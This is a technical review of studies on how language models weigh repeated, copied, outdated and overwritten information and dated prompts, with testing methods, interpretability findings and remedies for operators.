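| Social media side of the prompt | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 34 points |
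| The same table twice, from one account | 30 points |
| One table that names two accounts as its sources | 6 points |

In both cases with a repeated table, all the models ended up favoring social media over the government. A second account made little difference unless the table itself appeared again. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of people who supported a claim.

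An instruction to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order of preference. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. They trained the copy to match, on both prompts, the probabilities that the original model gave for the prompt without repetition, with 80% of the weight on the repeated version.

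Together with a prompt about credibility, this method reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced table from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The method also worked for kinds of source absent from the training data. But Schuster and colleagues trained only one small model, and the task was a forced choice between two tables.

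The remedy solves only half of the problem when facts have changed. A model that ignores repetition and trusts official sources would still choose an old government page over a new newspaper article. Official text can be slow to change, as the British treatment guidelines were.

### Copied news reports

Repeated text is common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. Their program broke the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of the runs found in either article appeared in both.

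This linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only 28% of the collection and so lacked many articles' near-copies. Among 150 linked pairs, the most common causes were news agency stories (52 pairs), sharing between titles with the same owner (40) and syndication (22). Another 27 pairs were linked by mistake because they shared text such as login pages.

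Metales and colleagues then asked four models whether claims were true. Eighty of the claims were false and about invented people, so the models could not check them against memory. The table shows how many of these false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
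| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Three copies persuaded the two smaller models far more often than one report did, and a note saying the copies were reprints of the same story made no significant difference. Ten copies were less persuasive than three, so a test that compared only one copy with ten would underestimate the effect of repetition.

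The names of the outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. Copies attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News were no more persuasive than copies attributed to invented outlets, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them less often.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story are only as much evidence as one report, so the model should have accepted about as many lies with the note as it did after a single report, which was 64%. Instead it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. A false note that the copies were independent had no significant effect. The model apparently treated any mention of a shared source as a warning, so a note that wrongly claimed a shared source could lead it to reject true news.

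Claims about well-known subjects are more relevant to changed facts. Metales and colleagues used 80 lies that contradicted known facts and 80 updates that they treated as true.

| Model | Claim | No report | Three copies | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 14B | Lies | 7% | 24% | 25% |
| phi4 14B | True updates | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lies | 6% | 31% | 51% |
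| Gemini 2.5 Flash | True updates | 6% | 39% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lies | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True updates | 6% | 11% | 41% |

With more reports, the models accepted more true updates but also more lies. They became readier to give up what they remembered, but hardly better at telling when they should. If an operator put a new document in the prompt three times, the model would probably accept more real changes, but the repetition would have much the same effect for a planted falsehood.

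### Removing copies without removing the update

Since notes don't work reliably, Metales and colleagues removed the copies before the model saw them, by grouping linked reports into chains and keeping only the earliest report from each. In a simulated news stream, this lowered the four models' acceptance rate by 10 to 24 percentage points for copied lies and by at most 4.2 points for true claims.

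Accepting any claim that appears in two separate chains, without using the model's judgement, is much less safe. The program linked 92% of lightly edited copies, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%, and each missed copy looked like a second source. As this calculation predicts, the rule accepted 57% of the copied lies. It accepted only half of the true claims.

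The program linked none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore added a check on the names, numbers, dates and quotations in each report. A report counted as a copy of an earlier one if fewer than 40% of these details were new. The check caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

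The researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles. With both checks running, phi4 accepted 14% of reworded lies, down from 67%. It accepted 34% when the rewriting model also invented extra details. The checks also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 points for phi4 and by 10 points for Llama, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims too. Nothing helped when two sources independently gave the same lie.

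The method needs adjusting before anyone uses it on facts that have changed. The old and new versions of a Wikipedia article may differ only in the name of the Master of the Horse. A program that looks for near-copies would link them, and keeping only the earliest would delete the update. The check on names can also fail, since "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names. It is safer to group reports by the answer they give and remove copies only within each group.

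Removing copies still leaves the old reports that were written independently. Hundreds of journalists separately reported on Orbán as prime minister, and all of their articles are out of date.

### A test with one new document and many old ones

Ouyang and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues in their study of reversed advice, used real changes but tested only one outdated passage at a time. The experiments that varied the number of reports used invented or disputed claims. An operator who wants to know how a system handles ten old articles and one new one therefore has to test it directly.

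The test starts with facts that have really changed, such as Hungary's prime minister. For each fact, the tester chooses one current document and keeps it the same throughout. The rest of the prompt varies:

- **Number:** none, one, three, five or ten old documents. Unrelated passages fill the remaining places, so that the prompt always contains 11 documents of similar length. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) used a similar control, replacing an unrelated statement with an obsolete one so that the amount of text stayed the same.
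- **Wording and outlet:** exact copies from one outlet, exact copies from different outlets, paraphrases from different outlets, and independently written reports.
- **Order:** the current document first or last.

A single old document is the same in all four kinds, so each fact needs 28 versions of the prompt, which gives 5,600 answers for 200 facts. The tester plots the stale-answer rate against the number of old documents, with a separate line for each kind of old document and each order. For a model that weighs evidence correctly, the lines should be nearly flat, since extra old reports made almost no difference in the earlier worked example.

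| Shape of the lines | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Low and flat | The model uses the current document regardless of how many old ones there are |
| High with one old document, then flat | The conflict itself is the problem, and the number of old documents adds little |
| Rising equally for copies and independent reports | The model responds to repeated text |
| Rising only when the outlets differ | The model responds to the number of named sources |
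| Very different for the two orders | Position matters, so a result from one order is unreliable |

Answers that give both versions need their own category, but they may be rare. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models read texts of about 1,000 words that contained two conflicting answers. Nearly all their replies gave one answer without mentioning the other. Most replies still didn't mention the conflict when the prompt no longer asked for only a name.

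A model that always follows the newest document would get a perfect score on this test. The tester therefore needs a second set of questions, about facts that have not changed, in which the lone new document is false. These facts should be ones that rarely change, and the false report should come from a weak source, so that doubt is the right response. Plotting the share of false updates the model accepts beside its stale-answer rate shows whether it can tell true updates from false ones. The results of Metales and colleagues suggest that many models can't make this distinction.

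To find which document decided the model's answer, it is better to remove one document at a time and ask the question again than to ask the model. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its decision most, the model was right for only 26% of questions. Removing documents one at a time is slower but measures each document's effect directly.

An operator can also use the lines to choose a remedy. Suppose the stale-answer rate is 10% with one old document and 40% with ten independent ones. If ten copies of one document also raise the rate to 40%, removing copies should help in a store with many reprints. If ten copies raise it only to 12%, removing them will achieve little, and the operator will have to deal with the age of the documents instead.

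## Testing a record in which values are overwritten

A hospital chart may list a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, as 5 mg in March, 4 mg in June and 3 mg in September. The old doses stay in the chart because a doctor may need them later. Server logs, order books and long conversations with an assistant also keep old values after each update. When a model is given the whole record and asked for the current value, it often answers with an earlier one, even though the order of the entries shows which is current. Psychologists who study this problem in people call it *proactive interference*, in which earlier values of an item disrupt recall of its latest value.

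### From three updates to 400

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard psychological test of this for language models. The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hammer". Each pair consists of a key, taken from a list of 46 categories, and a value. Each key receives between 3 and 400 values, and updates to different keys are interleaved at random. The model then has to give the latest value of every key.

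Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models made no mistakes at three updates per key. At 400, the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero accuracy.

The records also got longer as the updates accumulated, which could have caused the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the record the same and varied how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two keys but got fewer than 5% right when it had to report all 46. This rules out length as the only cause, though a question about more keys also requires a longer answer.

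Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, used a cleaner control, changing one variable repeatedly and filling the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines. In prompts of 20 lines, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time with two old values and 51% with eight. In prompts of 80 lines, the figures were 70% and 38%. Longer prompts made interference from old values worse, but without any old values the model was almost always right at every length. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the correct variable.

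Longer values also lowered accuracy. When Wang and Sun lengthened each value from one word to ten, with 20 updates per key, accuracy fell below 40% in every model. Their long values were strings of joined words, such as "AppleOrangeBanana", so models may do better with ordinary sentences.

Operators who run open models often compress the weights to 4 bits each to save memory. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) found in *Compress and Forget* that this compression lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.0% to 68.3% when a value such as a person's mood or occupation had changed 64 times. Accuracy on numerical values did not fall in this way. The average loss across all their tests was only about one point, which would be hard to see on a general benchmark, so operators should test the compressed model on overwritten values rather than rely on tests of the original.

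### Telling the model to ignore old values

Explicit instructions helped little. Late in the stream, Wang and Sun inserted "Forget all the previous updates to" followed by the key. At 100 updates this raised accuracy by less than ten points, and the errors now clustered on the values just before the instruction. Asking the model to concentrate on what came next helped no more. When asked to work out first where the answer would be, models correctly located it at the end of the stream, but their answers were no more accurate.

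Changing the format worked much better. Wang and Sun inserted a fake exchange in which a user asks for the current values and an assistant replies, and then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had at 30 to 45 without it. But the break weakens the influence of everything before it. In a patient's record, a break placed just before last week's change in warfarin dose might also make the model overlook an allergy recorded in 2019.

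Guo and colleagues got mixed results from a milder instruction. They wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals or ways of learning. In half of them, the user later mentions an old choice, as in "I am still thinking about vegan when I compare options". Telling the model that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these dialogues from 80% to 89%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 12% to 7%. Some of the errors may come from the ambiguous mention, which a reader could take for a change of mind. When the user instead called the old choice "no longer current", Qwen reached 63% and GPT-4o 98.5%.

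Instructions are still unreliable with newer models. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), two models released that year scored 27% and 54% on forgetting what a user had asked them to forget, with the full conversation in the context. This task differs from overwriting a value because the user wants the information removed rather than replaced.

### One obsolete statement in place of an unrelated one

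A single old value can mislead a model. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* tested two models on 74 questions from a history of 455 numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement replaces any conflicting lower-numbered one. The prompt explained this rule. Each question came with four statements, one giving the current fact and three unrelated, and both models answered all 74 correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact.

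| Model | Current + three unrelated | Current + obsolete + two unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 new errors gave the obsolete value. The length of the text barely changed, so neither length nor a general tendency to get distracted can explain these errors.

However, the "updates" in this test set are mostly false. The capital of France changes from Paris to Harare, and the chief executive of Microsoft from Satya Nadella to Steve Jobs. When given no statements, Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 questions right, but it correctly answered 19 of 26 other questions, whose facts had no earlier version. The obsolete values therefore often matched what the model had learned in training, and the new ones contradicted it. The model still answered "Harare" when the statement about Paris was missing, so parametric memory alone didn't override the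 new statement, but memory and the old statement together may have done so.

The paper acknowledges this and suggests reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. Until someone does so, the size of the drop is a better guide to some records than to others. A model has probably memorised the name of a company's former chief executive, so both its memory and the record support the old value, although a real successor is more plausible than Harare. No model has memorised a particular patient's warfarin dose, so only the record supports the old dose.

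In the same paper, raising the limit on text retrieved from the history from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the prompt always included the current statement. For the 74 questions with an older version, the prompt already included that version at the lower limit, so the extra statements only made a difficult choice between versions harder.

### The current value is still readable inside the model

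Language models don't seem to keep a running record and replace old values, as a person following a chart might cross out an old dose and note the new one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of boxes whose contents change, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They trained simple classifiers to read the boxes' contents from the models' internal numbers. Nearly 90% of the time, the classifiers could tell whether an object was in the box the question asked about, but they could place objects across all the boxes less than 30% of the time. Apparently the model gathers the relevant mentions only when it reaches the question, and by then old and new entries are equally available. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), standard attention has no mechanism for suppressing selected entries.

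Guo and colleagues looked for the point at which a model selects the wrong entry. They first checked whether a model that gives an old value has lost the current one. They used a classifier to identify the current preference, out of 21 possibilities, from the numbers in the model's last layer just before it answered. In dialogues where the model then gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was 3% to 6%. The last layer therefore still contained information about the current preference, although a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

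The next measurement concerned *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the place where the model is writing. A model has many attention heads, and each head divides its attention among the earlier positions. Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the attention to old and current values together went to old ones:

attention to old values / (attention to old values + attention to the current value)

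In Qwen, this share was 19 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was one point and could be due to chance. However, in all five models with reliable controls, conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values compared with prompts of equal length without such updates, even when the model answered correctly.

A correlation between attention and errors doesn't establish a cause, so Guo and colleagues used activation patching, the method Hossain and colleagues used on changes of office-holder. For each of 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong, they made a second prompt with the same values in the same places, but with the earlier entries assigned to other variables. Qwen answered these second prompts correctly. They then copied the activations of one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured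 how much of the lost preference for the current value each patch restored.

| Component copied from the successful run | Preference recovered |
|---|---|
| Internal state in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Internal state in late layers | 78% |
| Vectors that match old entries to the question | 49% |
| Vector that matches the current entry to the question | −21% |

The recovery from the third row suggests that the old entries match the question too well. Strengthening the current entry's match did not help. The recovery is partly built into the design, because the copied vectors come from entries about other variables. It is still useful evidence that the errors arise late and through matching, not because the model fails to read the update.

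Pythia-160M, a very small model, allowed more thorough tests. Removing the attention heads that favored old values corrected 38% of errors, compared with 9% for random heads from the same layers. Repairing the update's matching vector corrected 93% of errors when the question came right after the update, but 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

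### How old values dilute the current one

Simple arithmetic shows why more old values can make this worse. An attention head gives each entry a score, written *s*. To turn the scores into shares, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If *s*₀ is the score of the current value and there are *k* old ones, the current value's share is

e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k))

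If all the scores are equal, the *k* + 1 terms in the denominator are the same, so the current value gets 1/(*k* + 1). With four old values, that is 20%.

Now suppose the current value scores one point higher than each old value. Its term is e times as large as each of the others. Dividing the top and bottom by the common factor leaves

e / (e + k)

If the current value's attention score is *d* points higher than that of each of *k* overwritten values, its share of the attention is e^d/(e^d + *k*). With a one-point advantage, that share is about 40% for *k* = 4 and 15% for *k* = 16. The current value keeps at least half of the attention only if *d* is at least the natural logarithm of *k*.

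| Old values | Share with equal scores | Share with an advantage of 1 | Share with an advantage of 3 | Advantage needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 83% | 1.4 |
| 16 | 6% | 15% | 56% | 2.8 |
| 64 | 2% | 4% | 24% | 4.2 |
| 256 | 0.4% | 1% | 7% | 5.5 |

The current entry's score stays the same from row to row down the table. The entry still gets more attention than any single old value, but the old values together get more and more.

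The formula may also help explain the logarithmic decline in Wang and Sun's test. Around the halfway point, doubling *k* twice lowers the share from 67% to 50% to 33%, a loss of 17 points each time. The curve flattens at both ends, so the decline would not be logarithmic over the whole range.

This argument does not by itself explain the errors in the experiments. Guo and colleagues derived the dilution for a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share, but in their experiments they always took the most probable answer. A current value with a fixed advantage would then be chosen every time, however many old values there were. Errors require scores that vary from one record to the next, so that an old value sometimes scores highest, which becomes more likely as the number of old values grows. If the variation is independent Gumbel noise of unit scale, the chance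 that the current value has the highest score is again e^d/(e^d + *k*).

The latest entry doesn't always have an advantage either. Many models represent position by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on distance. Guo and colleagues give a simplified example in which the rotation repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position before the question and the old value is five positions before it, the odds favor the current value by about 6 to 1. Moving both values five positions further back reverses the odds, even though the current value still comes after the old one.

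### Redirecting attention, and its limits

If errors come from attending to the wrong entry, changing the attention should change the answer. Guo and colleagues wrote a program that finds the current and old values in a dialogue. In selected attention heads, it adds a number β to the score of the current value and subtracts β from the score of each old one. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by e^(2β). A version that worked better sets β separately for each prompt to reach a target ratio, which was about 55 to 1 in most of the models. This ratio is between attention to the current value and total attention to all the old ones, so this version also adjusts for the number of old values.

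| Model | Accuracy before | With redirected attention | With a written reminder instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 93% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (same β for every prompt) | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (same β for every prompt) | 41% | 42% | 99% |

The models kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Applying the change to random heads or positions did not produce comparable gains, so the effect depends on choosing the right ones.

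The repair is good evidence about the cause of the errors, but most operators can't use it. The program has to know the current value before it can redirect attention to it, and could simply give the answer. In the last column, the program instead inserted that value as a reminder before the question, which worked better in all the Qwen models and in Mistral. Redirecting attention also requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples for choosing the heads. The test dialogues used the same vocabulary and templates as those examples, and half of the dialogues contained the ambiguous mention of an old choice.

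### What current models get right and wrong

The strongest models now handle simple overwrites. Guo and colleagues gave models 36 records, each listing 256 old values of one identifier, such as a meeting room, before the current value. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 36 right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 34. GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times, even when allowed to reason briefly first. In another test, four recent reasoning models made bookings or schedules from histories of 24 or 96 instructions, some of which revised earlier ones. They chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and their other responses were unusable or incomplete rather than outdated.

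Good models still often fail on longer chains of changes. In the hardest test, a log describes 16 slots, each holding a parcel or a software build, and 2,048 operations, many of which rotate the contents of two to four slots. The model has to say what is in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 18 of 40, and in nine others it ran out of tokens before answering. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final contents.

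This probably has a different cause, although Guo and colleagues present it as the same failure in a more complex setting. The last entry about a slot doesn't name its contents, so the model has to trace the item back through a long series of moves. If it gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it will complete 250 moves without an error only 29% of the time. In one failed case, Opus traced the last 210 moves correctly and then picked the wrong slot. All 13 of its completed wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but after so many moves almost every item will have been in almost every slot. In practice, it is better to have ordinary software calculate the current state and give the model the result.

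GPT-5's perfect score also depends on how many values the question asks for. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a test similar to Wang and Sun's on 39 models, with up to 300 values for each of 46 categories. They scored recall of the latest values on a scale that combines accuracy at all loads and has a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 and GPT-5 only 99. Guo and colleagues asked about a single item, which is evidently much easier. An operator who needs 46 values from a log should consider asking for them in separate calls.

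Chattaraj and Raj suggest that reasoning models may be a poor fit for tracking changing information, partly because o1 scored 22.0. The newer o4-mini got the same score, which is exactly what a model would get if it were always right with three values per category and always wrong with ten or more. Such a sudden drop could mean that the models ran out of space for their answers, as reasoning models did in Wang and Sun's test. The later success of GPT-5 and Gemini on single items is evidence against the general claim.

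*ObGynLongBench* (2026) is a test based on the records of obstetric and gynecological patients. The best model scored 79.1% when it received only the relevant evidence and 68.7% when it received the full history. The full history adds irrelevant entries as well as outdated ones, so the drop can't be attributed to overwritten values alone.

### Does the first old value intrude, or the latest?

Studies disagree about which old value a model gives when it fails to give the current one. In the warfarin example, it matters whether the model answers 5 mg, the first dose, or 4 mg, the dose just before the current one.

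Chattaraj and Raj argue that models are biased toward early values. All 39 models they tested recalled the first value of a category better than the latest, whereas people in comparable experiments usually find the first value harder to recall. With three values per category, the wrong answers came mostly from the start of the record. As the number of values grew, the average position of the wrong answers moved to the middle, where it would also be if the models picked old values at random. The evidence for an early bias therefore comes mainly from the easiest condition, in which each category had only two old values and models made few errors.

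By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that when models gave an old value, they favored the most recent ones. With four old values, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value answers were the most recent of the four, compared with 25% expected from random choice. With eight, the figure was 44%, compared with 12.5%. The model never gave the first value in these tests. With 64 old values, all seven of GPT-4o's errors were among the two most recent old values.

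Wang and Sun saw both patterns. With few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the current one, and as updates increased, they spread back to the earliest values. This could reconcile the results from heavily loaded records, but not those from lightly loaded ones, where Chattaraj and Raj report errors from early values and the other two studies report errors from recent ones. The records' layout may explain this disagreement, though nobody has tested that. Chattaraj and Raj's records start with one value for each of the 46 categories, which looks like a complete list that a model could copy.

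Repetition can outweigh both effects. When a user in Guo and colleagues' dialogues mentioned an old choice again, at least 94.5% of the answers that gave an old value gave that one. A discharge note that mentions the March dose again could therefore lead the model to answer 5 mg, even if it would otherwise have answered 4 mg.

### Testing a chart or log

For a real record, the tester can prepare three versions of each question. The first contains the full history. The second keeps the values and positions of the earlier entries but assigns them to another item, so the 5 mg and 4 mg entries are about a different drug. The third contains only the current values. A model that fails on the third version cannot read the format. One that passes the third but fails the second has trouble with length or clutter, and one that fails only the first does so because of interference.

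The number of old values should vary, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64, because a chart that works after two changes may fail after 20. The tester should ask about one item and about all of them, and record which old value each wrong answer contains. Some histories should mention an old value again near the end and say clearly that it no longer applies. In Guo and colleagues' dialogues, moving such a mention closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of old answers from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

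The questions should be open-ended, as in a closed-book test. On one set of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it answered in free text or chose from a list, but old values made up 82% of its errors in free text and only 29% with a list.

A system that stores facts outside the model needs the same test on its final answers, because accuracy also depends on what reaches the model besides the top result. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) compared two stores that always ranked the same statement first. With the store that also passed on old versions without dates, accuracy was 29.5 points lower for one model and 65.6 points lower for another. The tester should also ask what the dose was in March, because a system that has thrown away the history will fail this question even though it gets every question about the current dose right.

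## Telling the model the date and when a fact stopped applying

The easiest remedy is to add a line or two to the prompt, since this doesn't change the search or the model's weights. An operator can choose among four kinds of line, which differ in how much they leave the model to work out. For example, on 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged provinces and abolished its 696 districts, so a postal address now names the ward and the province but no district. Suppose a search returns a 2024 document with the old address rule.

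| Line in the prompt | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date | "Today is 5 December 2026." | Whether the rule has changed, and to what |
| A date on each document | "Written in 2024." | Whether the rule has changed since 2024, and to what |
| A preference for the newest | "If documents disagree, use the newest." | Whether the newest document describes the present |
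| An end date and a replacement | "Applied until 30 June 2025. Since then, addresses name no district." | Whether the question is about a time before or after the change |

### Today's date

Many systems state today's date in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Stating the date often doesn't change the answer, and it didn't for most models in Phan and Nguyen's tests on Vietnamese addresses. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date every time they asked for it, but when they asked plain questions about places in merged provinces, it named only the old province every time.

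The date works better in the question than in the system prompt. Phan and Nguyen compared the two in eight models with reasoning switched off. Opening the question with "as of" and the month lowered the share of answers that named only the old province, by 74 percentage points in GPT-6 but by a margin that could be chance in one other model. In seven of the eight models, 10% to 86% of answers still named only the old province. With reasoning switched on and "as of" in the question, seven of the eight models never named only the old province. But with the date in the system prompt, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so in 70% to 78% of answers. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may only establish the current date, while one in the question limits what the question is about.

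Giving the model a tool for looking up the date is no substitute for stating the date. Of six models that had such a tool but no instruction to use it, five never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time.

The "as of" prefix can also make correct answers wrong. With the prefix, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to name a neighbouring province for places whose province had not changed, and their accuracy fell by 18 to 21 points. The accuracy of GPT-6 and the larger Claude models changed by three points at most. Operators should therefore test the prefix on unchanged facts too, and should not add it to questions that already name a time, such as "How did people write addresses in 2019?"

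A date in the system prompt can affect tasks that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with every date in 2024. Between a model's best and worst dates, scores differed by up to six points on multiple-choice questions, seven on programming and 14 on school mathematics. The typical difference between two dates is smaller, since these figures compare the extremes of a whole year. No date was consistently better than another, and rewording the system prompt caused about as much variation in the one model they checked. Anyone comparing two prompts should use the same date in both, but these results are no reason to leave the date out.

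### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

If a model can state the right date and still give an old answer, asking it for the date is a poor check. van Adrichem and colleagues studied a similar split with two measures of the current year:

- **The declarative year** is the year the model gives when asked. They averaged its answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year.
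- **The associative year** comes from verb tense. The model continues the words "In 1990 there", "In 1991 there" and so on. The associative year is the first one after which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were".

They then put "The current year is" and a target year in the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained with a year in its system prompt, the declarative year matched the target 94.6% of the time and the associative year 1.7% of the time. Without that training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The gap was narrower in some larger models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, where the declarative year always matched and the associative year matched 53.3% of the time. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the figures were 100% and 1.1%.

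The 1.7% success rate is weak evidence about whether a prompt can produce the shift of a year or two that a real system needs. It amounts to six of the 351 targets, and most of those 351 are years that no operator would enter, such as 1920 or 2200. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year was in the prompt, and it matched the target when the target was 2029.

It is even less informative about changed facts, because neither measure tests the model on one. Van Adrichem and colleagues separately asked two OLMo 2 models about 18 facts that change regularly, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Before any training as assistants, the models gave the answer that was current at their training cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. Yet both models' associative year was within a year of the cutoff.

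The prompts for these factual questions didn't include a date, so the study doesn't show whether changing either year would change the answers. The split does show that a model has no single internal date that an operator can reset with one line. A correct answer to "What year is it?" confirms only that the model received the date, so a tester has to ask factual questions to find out whether the date affects those answers too.

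### Dated documents and a preference for the newest

Dating each document shows the model how old the evidence is, but may help little. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models an old and a new passage about a place affected by a reform. These models had not learned of the reform, so they depended on the passages. Between 14% and 30% of their answers were outdated, and adding the date of each passage improved the results by at most four percentage points. Five models that had learned of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time without dates, which left few errors for dates to correct.

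An instruction to prefer the newest document tells the model how to use the dates. It also matches what people would do, according to *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which treats outdated information as a separate type of conflict. But Ouyang and colleagues included both the dates and this instruction in their prompts, and one outdated passage still lowered every model's score by more than 20 points. Their result doesn't show how much the instruction helped.

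A model that perfectly followed the instruction to prefer the newest document would still make mistakes, because that document may be a history of the Orbán years, a false report, or the most recent of five outdated articles. The model needs to know when the rule stopped applying, and the date a document was written is only a substitute for that.

### The same document at two dates

Ahmed and colleagues tested that date directly. They took 50 cases from their collection of reversed advice and rules, all with official sources that clearly identify when the old version stopped applying. The model received a document with the old version, a question, an evaluation date, and an old and a current answer to choose from. Each question appeared in two prompts that differed only in the evaluation date. In the first, the date fell while the document was still valid, so the old answer was correct. In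 the second, it fell after the change, so the current answer was correct.

They ran each pair in three forms: with dates only, with a sentence saying when the document stopped applying, and with the same information in a small table. They measured an *applicability gap*:

share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after the change

The gap is 100 points for a model that always switches correctly and zero for one that ignores the evaluation date.

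| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Given only dates, Qwen2.5-72B made the required switch in six of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in seven. When the end date was stated, Qwen switched in all 50, whether the date was in a sentence or a table. Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less, so stating an end date does not reliably help them.

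Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have the dates but do not reliably use them. This is only partly fair, because the prompts that give only dates do not include the fact that the advice was withdrawn. A model given a document from 2018 and a question from 2024 can work out that the advice is six years old, but unless it learned of the change in training, it can only estimate the chance that the advice still holds. Keeping the old answer may then be reasonable. The experiment is better evidence that large models use an end date when they get one than that they misuse ordinary dates.

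The task was also easier than a real one because the current answer was one of the two options. If a note states only that a rule has ended, a model that never learned the replacement has no current answer to give. If the prompt includes both the end date and the replacement, the model only has to compare two dates. Ordinary software can also do this, so an operator with a small model could have a program compare the dates and write the result into the prompt.

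### Swapping the date inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching to see how the evaluation date affects the answer. They tested each large model on up to 20 questions where the date changed the preferred answer. They ran the prompt with the earlier date and saved the numbers the model computed at the words of that date. Then they ran the prompt with the later date and replaced the numbers at the same place with the saved ones. The model's preference moved back to the old answer, even though the text still gave the later date.

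They measured the shift on a scale where each point multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7. The swap moved Qwen's preference by 23.08 points and Llama's by 7.82, almost exactly as much as changing the date in the text did. Swapping the numbers at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved Qwen's preference by 0.04 points and Llama's by 0.03.

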